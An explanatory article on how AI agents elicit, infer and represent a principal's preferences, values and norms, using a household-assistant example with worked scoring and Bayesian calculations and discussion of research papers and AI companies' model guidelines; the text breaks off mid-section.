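# How AI agents learn people's norms and values and act on them

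## What an agent has to learn: preferences, values and norms

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, for example by booking a ticket, sending a message or paying an invoice. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Facts about people are harder for an agent to find than timetables or prices. The agent needs some idea of what its principal wants from the task, what she cares about more generally, and what the people around her expect her to do or not do. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how programs and people interact, call these preferences, values and norms respectively. An agent can learn them by elicitation, which means asking people questions or offering them choices, or by inference, which means working them out from what people do or say without asking directly.

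Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, imagine a personal agent for every citizen, which learns her preferences and then deals with taxi firms, energy suppliers and other services for her. Suppose that Leila has one. It handles her travel, her messages and her purchases. She dislikes handing personal data to companies and she also dislikes overpaying, and the two collide most weeks, because the cheapest booking site is usually the one that wants her date of birth and phone number. She lives with her husband Tomas and their sixteen-year-old daughter Nora, who share the family calendar and the shopping account and so live with much of what the assistant does. Leila is its principal. (Some researchers use the word more widely. For Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, anyone who can choose actions within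 the system is a principal, which would take in Tomas and Nora, and the one an agent works for is its "user".)

### Three things that come apart

A preference is one person's ranking of two or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Strict preference runs only one way, so if Leila prefers the early train to the late one, she does not also prefer the late one. Economists often add that a person can compare any two options, but many people can't, or have never needed to. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no reason to rank the other four. Similarly, Leila may not have a complete ranking of airlines for an agent to learn. A preference may also have no deeper reason behind it, as when Leila simply likes window seats.

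A value is something, such as privacy or fairness, that a person considers important in itself and uses to judge options. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used account of values for survey research. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Values also hold across situations, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular action or setting. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. A person's value system is their ranking of values by importance, which can be written as an order or as weights.

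Almost every action involves more than one value. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with pleasure, novelty and independence. Each value's weight in the decision depends on how important it is to the person and how relevant it is to the act.

A norm is a shared expectation that an action is required, forbidden or allowed in a given situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people usually maintain norms through sanctions (penalties or visible disapproval), which can be as slight as a cold look or gossip. Many norms apply only to some members of a group, and they don't have to be written down.

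Booking a flight can show how preferences, values and norms differ. At 10:15 on a Thursday night, an AI assistant finds two flights for Leila's work trip to Lisbon. One costs €90 and leaves at noon on Sunday, and the other costs €160 and leaves early on Monday. Leila picks the cheap one, which is her preference. She also values time with her family, and Sunday afternoon is the only part of the week when all three of them are at home, so by that standard the Monday flight is better. The cheap fare expires at midnight, and someone should ask her colleague Piet whether the meeting is still on before she pays. But her office has a norm against messaging colleagues after eight in the evening. That norm applies whatever Leila prefers or values, and a late message would probably bother Piet about as much if it came from her assistant.

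An assistant that knew only her choice would conclude that €70 matters more to her than a Sunday at home. That may be true, but she may instead have overlooked the departure day or be short of money this month. An assistant that relied only on her values would overrule a choice she had just made.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, distinguish values, which motivate a person from within, from norms, which are mutual expectations that motivate her from outside. They count laws, guidelines and contracts as norms, along with looser commitments. They also hold that a norm differs from a rigid rule because a person may depart from it if she can justify doing so. Part of learning a norm is therefore learning which reasons other people will accept for breaking it. If Piet's own flight for the next morning had been cancelled, he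 would welcome a message at a quarter past ten, but a question about a €90 fare is a weaker excuse for sending one.

Their examples, mostly from the pandemic, show that values, norms and conduct can diverge in many ways. In one, a person accepts a vaccination that her religious principles oppose. In another, a person refuses to wear a mask where the norm requires one. In a third, most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. The third case is a problem for any agent that learns norms from official documents, because a staff handbook, for example, may contain rules that nobody in the office follows.

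Inner and outer motives are not fully separate. Conformity, which includes restraint from acts that would upset people or violate their expectations, is one of the ten basic values on Schwartz's list. Leila may keep quiet after eight because she fears Piet's irritation or because she believes that evenings belong to families, and her silence looks the same either way. Ajmeri and colleagues concede that existing measures of compliance cannot distinguish norms that people have made their own from norms they follow for fear of sanctions. The difference would show if Leila changed jobs, because she would no longer fear Piet's irritation but would still believe that evenings belong to families.

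### Why a sensor cannot pick them up

Philosophers call a state of mind intentional when it is about something, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. Early agent researchers borrowed the idea. *Agents as Intentional Systems* (1994) uses "intentional notions" to mean attitudes such as believing, wanting and hoping, which people attribute to one another to explain and predict behaviour. Values are also intentional in this sense, because a value is someone's belief about a desirable goal. Norms are too, though a group holds them.

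Philosophers disagree about what it means for a group to hold an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) notes that two people can each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow without intending to visit it together, and many philosophers conclude that shared attitudes are more than a sum of private ones. Boella (2004), in *Attributing mental attitudes to social entities*, models a system of norms as if it were an agent, with the rules as its goals. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, explains norms using only people's beliefs about each other. She gives the example of the last person left alive on earth. A broken chair would still exist, but truth-telling and reciprocity would not, because norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them. An assistant does not need to settle this dispute. On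 any of these accounts, a norm depends on what people expect and believe, while a camera or a message log records only what they do.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to people's norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) observes that a purely behavioural account could not tell a shared rule of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone brushes, but they would do so whatever they expected of others. A norm can also be in force where nobody is seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. The norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone, even though nobody was sharing.

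Asking people for their own opinions isn't enough to identify a norm either, because a norm depends heavily on what people expect of others. In a study from the same year, every landlord interviewed was willing to let to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If the assistant's logs contain no messages sent in Leila's office after eight, the cause could be a norm, or everyone could be tired. Evidence of how people react when somebody does write would help the assistant tell which.

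Preferences look easier to measure, because choices can be observed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without any reference to the mind. Most economists have not gone that far. Treating goods themselves as the objects of preference is difficult partly because people want goods for what they can do with them. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a house or build one. Leila could be buying a second phone for work, for Nora, or to avoid giving shops her real number.

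The opposite mistake is to attribute too much. One can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants light, but this adds nothing, because a simpler account predicts the same behaviour. The same test is useful for an assistant's model of its user. "Leila values privacy" is worth recording if it helps predict what she will do in a new situation, such as which doorbell camera she will refuse to buy. If it only restates her past bookings, the list of bookings is enough.

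### Why writing the rules down is not enough

The older way to control a computer's behaviour is to specify it in advance. Wooldridge notes in *Intelligent Agents* that a programmer ordinarily has to anticipate, plan and code every action the machine performs. Some of what Leila wants works well as rules written in advance, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending her passport scan to anyone but an airline.

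Most of the rest is hard to write down as rules, partly because nobody has a full list. Bicchieri contrasts employment contracts, which spell out duties and penalties, with the norms that govern daily working life, which are often unspoken and much less specific. Leila picked up her office's norms as any newcomer does, and she could not list them. "No messages after eight" is easy to code, but its exceptions are open-ended, and a rule that tried to include them would soon need more rules for interpreting it. Norms and values also change, and each influences the other, so even a good list goes out of date.

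### Three steps of value inference, and three more

An agent has to learn any preferences, values and norms that a programmer cannot supply. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work on values into the steps of identification, estimation and aggregation. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not test a working system. Earlier studies had mostly taken up the steps one at a time, and little research had explored how an error in one step affects the next.

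Identification means finding out which values are relevant in a given context. Liscio and colleagues consider ready-made lists, such as Schwartz's ten values, too generic for practical use, and experts drew up these lists without the people concerned. For example, privacy matters in half of what the assistant does for Leila, but it is not one of Schwartz's ten. The useful list might be privacy, cost and durability for purchases, while for messages courtesy might replace cost.

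Estimation means working out how a particular person ranks the values on that list. Liscio and colleagues distrust direct questions about values because they think the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and do not match real behaviour. They prefer to combine people's choices with the reasons people give for them, since an action alone seldom shows which value lay behind it. They also expect the agent to ask the person concrete follow-up questions about why she did a certain thing, because people are often unaware of their priorities until a situation forces them to choose.

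A person's ranking of values may change with context. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, a visually impaired man who puts safety above privacy when he travels. His agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. When Charlie travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, the agent doesn't need to give up any privacy. The paper treats this as a change in Charlie's value preferences. Schwartz's account allows another reading, in which Charlie's ranking stays the same but safety is less at stake when Dave is with him. If the first reading is right, an agent needs a separate ranking for each context. It would have much less to learn under the second, because it would need only one ranking and a good understanding of the situation.

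Aggregation combines several people's value systems into one. Leila's work trip barely needs it, but the shared shopping account does, because Tomas would trade any amount of data for a discount and Nora would like nobody to see what she orders. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) say that agreements among agents are hard to keep in line with moral values partly because the people behind the agents weigh those values differently.

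Dividing the process into steps helps to locate the fault when the outcome looks wrong. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, a citizen in an online consultation about Covid rules, whose estimated value system differs markedly from that of society as a whole. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the system may have misread her behaviour. Or she may dispute that she differs from the others at all, in which case the agent needs to re-examine how it combined people's values. The agent returns to a different step in each case. An assistant that keeps buying things Nora objects to could check the same possibilities.

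The scheme produces a set of value systems, but an assistant that completed all three steps perfectly would still not know what to do on Thursday night. Three more jobs remain.

One is grounding, which means stating what a value means in a particular setting so that the agent can score actions by it. An agent can't choose a booking site from "privacy ranks above cost" alone. For purchases, privacy might mean how few companies receive Leila's address. For messages, it might mean that nobody outside the conversation can read them, and on the family account, that Nora's orders don't show up on Tomas's phone. A mistake here is easy to miss, because the agent can have the ranking right and still measure the wrong thing. How to write values and norms in a form that a program can compute with is a large, separate question.

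An agent also has to learn norms. Liscio and colleagues treat norms mainly as something that a society's values can give rise to, whereas Leila's assistant has to deal with norms that already exist, in an office whose staff it does not serve. It has to find out what conduct a norm covers, whom the norm applies to and when, and what happens to people who break it. Murukannaiah and colleagues suggest that an agent learn value preferences by watching what its principal does, whether she approves of what the agent does, and whether other people sanction it. Those sanctions are also some of the best evidence that a norm exists. For example, the assistant can learn something from Piet's curt reply at half past ten that it could not learn from Leila's own history.

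The agent then has to act, even though values and norms may conflict and its estimates may be wrong. Murukannaiah and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a phone's ringer and always puts safety above privacy. It rings aloud whenever a relative calls, so if its owner spends the week in meetings, it repeatedly breaks the norm of silence and is sanctioned for it. The agent follows the ranking it was given but behaves badly because it ignores where the phone is. They argue that an agent should also weigh the preferences of others whom its actions affect, and somebody has to choose how much weight those preferences get. On Thursday night, Leila's assistant could point out to her that the €90 flight leaves on Sunday, and wait until eight the next morning to ask Piet, at the risk of losing the fare.

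## Choosing how to represent values and norms

An assistant has to store what it learns about Leila in some form, and that form limits how it can use the information later. It could keep a weighted sum of scores, a strict order of priority, a separate score for each value, a set of rules, or plain text. Most real systems will mix these forms, but trying each one on the same purchase helps us compare them.

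Suppose Nora needs running shoes and three sellers have the pair she wants. Leila cares about cost and privacy. For purchases, the assistant measures privacy by counting the companies that will receive the family's address. It then scores cost and privacy from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Price | Companies that get the address | Cost score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace | €80 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
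| Brand's own shop | €100 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Local shop | €130 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Five forms

To compute a weighted sum, the assistant multiplies each score by a weight for how important that value is, then adds the results. With weights of 0.5 each, the brand's shop gets 0.6 and the other two get 0.5. The brand's shop wins when the weight on privacy is between 0.4 and 0.6. The marketplace wins below that range, and the local shop wins above it. This method can rank any seller the assistant can score, including one it has never seen. It also commits the assistant to an exchange rate between money and privacy, which at equal weights makes keeping the address from one more company worth €5. Leila might accept that rate when buying shoes but be appalled if the assistant applied it to Nora's medical records.

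A weighted sum can never rank some reasonable compromises first. If the brand's shop charged €110 and passed the address to six companies, it would score 0.4 on both values. One of the other two sellers would have a weighted total of at least 0.5, whatever the weights. A person who dislikes extremes could still prefer the brand's shop, but no choice of weights would reproduce her preference.

With a strict priority order, the assistant compares options by the most important value and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If privacy comes first, it buys from the local shop, even at €1,300. That suits the few things Leila would not give up for any amount of money. But exact ties are rare when scores are fine-grained, so cost would almost never affect the choice. A threshold is often more sensible. If the assistant requires a privacy score of at least 0.6 and then takes the cheapest seller,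 it buys from the brand's shop. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes thresholds of this kind. The more a value matters to an agent, the higher the score it tries to reach before it is satisfied.

The assistant could also keep the scores separate. It could then discard any seller that another one beats on every value, such as a fourth shop that charges €105 and passes the address to five companies. The original three would remain, and somebody would have to choose between them. Separate scores can show Leila what she would give up with each option, but they don't always produce a decision.

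Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, score each action twice against each value, once for doing it and once for skipping it. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and doing and skipping the same action cannot both be praiseworthy under the same value. The second score distinguishes actions that are good but optional from those that are wrong to skip. If Leila gives Piet a lift to the airport, that is kind, but she does nothing wrong if she doesn't offer. If she knows that his meeting has moved and doesn't tell him, she does do something wrong. On their account, kindness supports permitting the lift, but it supports an obligation only where skipping the action would be bad.

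Rules suit requirements that an agent either meets or misses. For example, the rule "When the school sends a consent form, get a parent's signature by Friday noon, unless the trip is off" has a condition, a deadline and an exception. A weighted sum handles such a rule badly, because a signature on Friday afternoon isn't nearly as good as one on Friday morning. Serramia and colleagues write a norm more simply, as a condition attached to an action that agents must, may or must not perform, so a deadline or an exception has to go into the condition.

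Leila can read a rule and correct it, and a program can check it quickly. But rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses the familiar example of a park that bans vehicles to protect pedestrians. If someone in the park is injured, the ban, read literally, keeps the ambulance out. A rule alone also doesn't indicate how bad it would be to break it.

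Plain text can include the reason for a preference. Suppose the assistant stores this note: "Leila hates giving out her phone number, but accepts it for flights because airlines text her about delays." A language model could infer from the reason that she would probably give her number to a ferry company too. On a larger scale, Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document that explains its intentions for them and the reasons behind those intentions, which it introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Some researchers give such text a fixed layout, as in "values cards", which record what a person pays attention to when making a choice.

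The drawback is that the word "hates" doesn't show how much Leila would give up to keep her number private, and two models might read the note differently. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's outputs may not always follow the company's document.

### Grounding and weight

To score options by a value, an agent needs both a grounding and a weight for it. Montes and colleagues illustrate grounding with gender equality, which could mean equal pay and promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. For equality of wealth, they suggest an agent could use the Gini index, a standard measure that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount. An agent that cared a lot about equality would act when the index was still low. They score such goals by degree because they consider "met" or "not met" too crude for values. They want people to supply the groundings, but leave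 open how an agent should obtain them.

A mistake in the grounding can look like a mistake in the weight. Suppose the assistant gives privacy a weight of 0.55 and orders the shoes from the brand's shop. Leila cancels the order and pays €130 at the local shop. The assistant could conclude that it set the weight too low, since any weight above 0.6 would have led it to the local shop. Or the grounding may be wrong, because Leila may object only to data brokers, firms that sell personal details, and not care how many companies have the address. Both the marketplace and the brand's shop deal with a broker. If privacy means keeping the address from brokers, both score 0 on it, and the local shop ranks first with the weight still at 0.55.

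Both corrections fit the cancelled order, but they lead to different purchases later. Next month Leila wants a rucksack. One online seller charges €100 and shares addresses with four delivery and payment firms, none of them a broker. The local shop charges €130. An assistant that had raised the weight on privacy to 0.7 would buy from the shop, wasting €30. If another seller offered the rucksack for €80 and shared addresses with a single company, a broker, the same assistant would buy it, because sharing with one company barely lowers the offer's privacy score. The assistant could avoid both mistakes by asking Leila why she cancelled the shoes.

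The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Suppose a fourth shoe seller charges €180 and gives the address to ten companies. Nobody would buy there, but if the assistant stretches its cost scale to run from €80 to €180 to include it, the brand's shop now scores 0.8 on cost and the local shop 0.5. At equal weights, the local shop wins by 0.75 to 0.7. Keeping the address from one company is now worth €10 instead of €5, although Leila hasn't changed her mind. An assistant should therefore keep its scales fixed or store the exchange rate directly.

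### General or context-specific values

Designers also have to decide how broad the values should be. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer et al., 2022) compares Schwartz's ten general values with lists made for a particular subject. The paper introduces Axies, a method for making such lists, and applies it to comments that Dutch residents wrote in spring 2020 to explain their choices in two public consultations. One was about lifting Covid restrictions (59,461 comments) and the other was about a municipality's energy policy (3,221 comments).

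Six annotators worked in two groups of three. Each annotator first read comments alone and noted the values behind them. Software picked each new comment to be as different as possible from those already shown and from the values the annotator had already noted, so nobody had to read the whole collection. This took a little over an hour per subject. Each group then spent about two hours merging its members' lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values. This produced two lists for each subject, each with 9 to 14 values. The Covid lists included mental health and belonging to a group, while the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence.

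Another 74 people evaluated the lists. Two policy experts rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policy maker, without knowing which list the value came from. For each subject, they rated the values specific to it well above Schwartz's. The other 72 people, recruited online, judged how clear the values were and used them to label a sample of 100 comments per subject. With the specific lists, they found more values per comment and agreed with one another more often. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached a level that statisticians call fair.

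Schwartz's list had some advantages. Participants found its values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid ones, perhaps because psychologists have refined Schwartz's values for years. The experts found the list more useful for Covid, which affected most of life, than for the narrower subject of energy. Values listed for one subject aren't always specific to it. The experts rated "control", from a Covid list, higher for energy than for Covid.

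The study has limits. All six annotators were researchers who worked on values, and both experts were graduate students. The two groups produced overlapping but different lists for the same subject, and agreement among the labellers was low whichever list they used. More importantly for Leila, no agent acted on any of these values. The results are fairly good evidence that people recognise specific values more reliably in what others write, but only weak evidence that an assistant with a list of specific values would make better choices for one person.

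Specific lists also take work, because somebody has to make a separate list for travel, messages and purchases. Liscio and colleagues note that privacy can mean control over one's information or freedom from intrusion. An assistant that interrupts Nora's evening with spoken reminders intrudes on her, even though she keeps control of her information. A general heading such as "privacy" could still help link entries on different lists, so that the assistant can use what it learns from Leila's shopping to make a first guess about privacy in her messages.

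### Preferences, norms or values as the target

Researchers also disagree about what an agent should represent. Many economists and AI researchers would use a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by probability. First, she must be able to compare any two gambles. Second, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Third, no outcome may be so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Fourth, if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third gamble in the same proportion must not change her preference.

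The argument for this approach is that it leaves nothing out. An outcome's description can include that Piet got a message at half past ten and was annoyed, so utility can cover norms as well as prices. Breaking the conditions can also be costly, because someone whose preferences run in a circle might pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with and less money.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replies that a rational person need not meet these conditions. Some of her values may have no common measure, in which case she cannot compare every pair of options. A utility number also loses the meaning of the values behind it, and the theory puts no limit on which preferences are acceptable, so a stalker's preferences could meet all four conditions. On the point about comparison, a defender of utility can answer that the assistant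 has to buy from one of the shops and that whatever it does will imply some exchange rate, so it is better to make the rate explicit and ask Leila when she seems unsure. That answer is convincing for choosing shoes, but it does not address the objection about the stalker's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For example, a good human secretary keeps confidences and doesn't lie to suppliers, even when her employer would like her to. The appeal is that Piet can rely on this without knowing anything about Leila's preferences. But norms for a role leave most daily choices open. No professional code settles whether €70 is worth a Sunday at home, so the assistant would still have to learn Leila's preferences. People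 who disagree about privacy would probably also disagree about what an assistant's role should be.

A third group treats values as criteria for making choices. Serramia and colleagues describe them as criteria for telling right actions from wrong ones. Montes and colleagues say an agent can use values to judge plans, outcomes and even norms. The main advantage is that knowing Leila's values gives an assistant a starting point when her past choices don't cover the case. The assistant could also notice when a norm no longer serves any purpose she cares about.

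Criteria can't settle a choice until someone supplies groundings and weights. The two papers also differ on what to judge. Montes and colleagues hold that a norm is good only to the extent that its effects are good, while Serramia and colleagues start from whether the action itself is good to do or to skip. Suppose the assistant reads Nora's private messages to find out her shoe size, the shoes fit, and she never learns how it knew. The effects seem fine, but Leila would object to the assistant reading the messages at all.

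These arguments rest on theory and examples, not on a trial that compared different kinds of assistants serving the same people. A household assistant can combine these approaches. Norms for its role would limit what it may do for anyone, and Leila's values would guide it in unfamiliar situations. A utility function would be good enough for narrow, repeated choices such as which fare to buy.

### Where every format runs into trouble

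How far an agent should trust a way of judging can depend on context. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. A rule that sends it to people in immediate danger favours the patient. Counting lives saved favours the insulin, but only if the blockade lasts, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that well. Szabo and Modgil therefore cut the weight of the lives-saved count to a tenth when the robot evaluates the insulin room, but not when it evaluates the patient's room.

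Changing weights for one option at a time can lead an assistant to reject an option that is better by every standard. Suppose a new shop scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.3 on cost, where higher is better, while a familiar one scores 0.8 and 0.2. The new shop's privacy score rests on its own promises, so the assistant cuts the weight on privacy to a tenth for that shop only, and rescales the two weights to add up to 1. Starting from equal weights, the new shop now gets about 0.35 and the familiar one 0.5. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of methods can produce this result, and they argue that it is not necessarily a fault. For a personal assistant, lowering the doubtful score would be cleaner, because the weight would still describe how much Leila cares about privacy and the doubt would apply only to the shop.

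People refuse to trade some values for anything else. Leila might say that no discount could justify exposing Nora's private messages. The assistant could assign that outcome an enormous cost, say a million euros, but then a one-in-ten-thousand risk would count as €100, and it would refuse to buy shoes from any site whose login page looked slightly suspicious. Ranking the privacy of the messages strictly above everything else is worse, because any extra risk of exposure would outweigh every other consideration. A rule against deliberately sharing the messages, combined with a limit on acceptable risk, is closer to how careful people behave, although somebody still has to set the limit.

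Norms can also conflict with each other. Serramia and colleagues discuss a game in which agents walk between two points and find litter in their way. One possible norm permits them to kick it aside, another obliges them to clean up litter in their path, and a third obliges them to clean up all the litter they see. The first two are incompatible, and the third makes the second redundant, so the designer should enact only one of the three. Leila's assistant, however, cannot repeal a norm. Suppose her office has a norm against late messages but also expects same-day answers to clients. If a client asks at nine in the evening for a figure that only Piet has, the assistant needs to know which norm takes priority, or it has to ask Leila.

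A norm can also conflict with a value, and then the assistant has no common unit for comparing them. Ajmeri and colleagues note that researchers usually write norms as logic or rules but infer values from behaviour as hidden preferences. No existing framework covers both. An assistant that stores "no messages after eight" and "family time: 0.4" cannot calculate how much family time would justify disturbing Piet. One solution is to score each norm by the values it promotes, as Montes and colleagues and Serramia and colleagues do in different ways. But such a score would not reflect that the office norm binds Leila whatever she values.

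Ajmeri and colleagues suggest watching for events that reveal a mismatch between norms and values, such as repeated breaches, open objections or signs that people find enforcement unfair. A pattern of breaches suggests that a norm no longer fits, though a single breach may mean nothing. They also propose that people test norms through small, low-risk breaches they can justify. An assistant should be slow to try this on Leila's behalf, since she would be the one to lose her colleagues' goodwill.

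### Broad values in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies face a similar choice between values and rules when they decide how a model should treat everyone who uses it. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and that, besides following specific instructions, they now also need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

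The company also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style will now adapt to what people prefer. But the company kept many rules, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most remain as defaults, which users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. A chain of command still determines which instructions take priority when they conflict. The revised Spec therefore combines several of the forms above, with values in plain text, an order of priority among instructions, and some fixed rules.

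OpenAI had earlier been wary of giving its models broad goals. In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, the company explained that benefiting humanity was its own goal and not one for the models to pursue independently. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The October version keeps some of that caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. By that standard, Leila's assistant would be wrong to book the Monday flight on the expectation that she would later agree.

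Mowshowitz considers the five values good but notes that they often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help much with hard cases. Mowshowitz also describes the five as rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution, so the move away from rules is only partial. It is too early to tell whether the new approach works. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Newsroom America reports that the company has not yet shared results from the new training methods it is exploring. The values would soon conflict in Leila's household. If Tomas asked the assistant what Nora had ordered, honesty would be a reason to tell him, but care for Nora might be a reason to let her tell him herself.

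## Asking people to compare options, and choosing the next question

An assistant that scores options by weighted values needs to know the weights. Leila probably couldn't state them, since few people know whether privacy matters to them twice as much as money, but she can usually pick between two offers. In elicitation by paired choices, the assistant shows her two options, records which one she takes, and works out which weights would make that choice likely.

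### From a choice to a weight

Suppose the assistant finds the same Lisbon hotel room on two sites. It scores each site from 0 to 10 on privacy and on cost, where a higher cost score means a lower price. Site X requires only a name and an email address but charges more, so it scores 8 on privacy and 4 on cost. Site Y is cheaper but also requires a date of birth and a phone number, so it scores 4 on privacy and 8 on cost.

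These scores are the options' features. An option's utility, U, is their weighted sum. People don't always take the option with the higher utility, so researchers usually assume that a bigger lead only makes the choice more likely. The standard formula is the logistic rule:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(Y) − U(X)))

Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives X a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

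To keep the arithmetic short, the assistant considers only two hypotheses about Leila. Under the privacy hypothesis, her weights are 0.7 for privacy and 0.3 for cost. Under the cost hypothesis, they are 0.3 for privacy and 0.7 for cost. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5.

If the privacy hypothesis is true, X has a utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, and Y has 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. X's utility is 1.6 higher, so Leila should choose it with probability 0.83. Under the cost hypothesis the utilities swap, so the probability of X is 0.17.

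Leila chooses X. By Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of her choice under that hypothesis, which gives 0.416 for privacy and 0.084 for cost. It then divides both by their total, 0.5, so the privacy hypothesis has a posterior probability of about 0.83. If Leila also picks the more private offer from another pair with the same scores, that probability rises to 0.96. If she picks the cheaper one instead, it falls back to 0.5.

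The result also depends on the scale of the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, X would lead by only 0.16, and Leila's choice would raise the probability of the privacy hypothesis to just 0.54. Setting the scale of the scores therefore means making an assumption about how consistently she chooses. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a study of robots that learn what their users want, notes that one can add a multiplier for consistency and learn it along with the weights.

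Real hotel sites differ in more than two ways, and one choice doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that she liked the small classes, but the standard model treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as an equally likely reason. To address this, they have a language model list reasons for choosing either option, condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition, and learn weights for only those dimensions.

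They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, 20 choices each. The ten dimensions predicted choices left out of the training data better than ten random ones did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. After each choice, some participants could also keep or delete each of the model's inferences. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films, though film participants still preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes. Leila's approval of her profile is therefore weak evidence that it will predict her choices.

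### Rating scales and value questionnaires

The assistant could instead ask Leila to rate the importance of privacy and cost from 0 to 100. That takes two quick answers, but she could give both a 90.

Many people rate several qualities as highly important when asked about each one separately. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities in AI responses and then scored 29,347 responses. The average importance rating was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factual accuracy and 86.8 for fluency. Thirty-three people gave all seven qualities the same rating. An assistant can't learn much about trade-offs from such ratings, whereas asking people to choose between two options forces them to make a trade-off.

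The importance ratings also poorly predicted which concrete features people rewarded. Chen and colleagues measured each quality in the text, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. On average, people who rated a quality as more important did not reliably reward the matching text feature more. The feature most strongly associated with high scores was length, which the survey did not include.

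The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who gave a quality higher priority scored models higher if other participants had perceived those models as strong on it. The failure was partly due to how the qualities were measured, because a count of cautionary phrases is a bad measure of what people mean by "safe". Specific requests were more informative than abstract priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length.

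Even so, information about the individual improved predictions of choices between responses by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Most participants had held only about six conversations, so the result may change with a longer history. Early on, though, Leila's assistant may do better with a good model of typical customers than with a detailed profile of her.

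Value questionnaires cover broader matters, such as religion or trust in strangers, and an agent can compare one person's answers with those of thousands of others. But an answer such as "privacy is important to me", like a note in plain text, doesn't show how much money the person would give up for more privacy.

### How much a question can reveal

Some pairs of options are more informative than others. Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty on average. If one hypothesis has probability p and the other 1 − p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which equals 1 bit when the two are equally likely.

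Before the hotel question, the assistant's uncertainty is 1 bit. Whichever site Leila picks, one hypothesis will end up at 0.83 and the other at 0.17, which leaves 0.65 bits. The expected gain is therefore about 0.35 bits. The same calculation works for any other pair:

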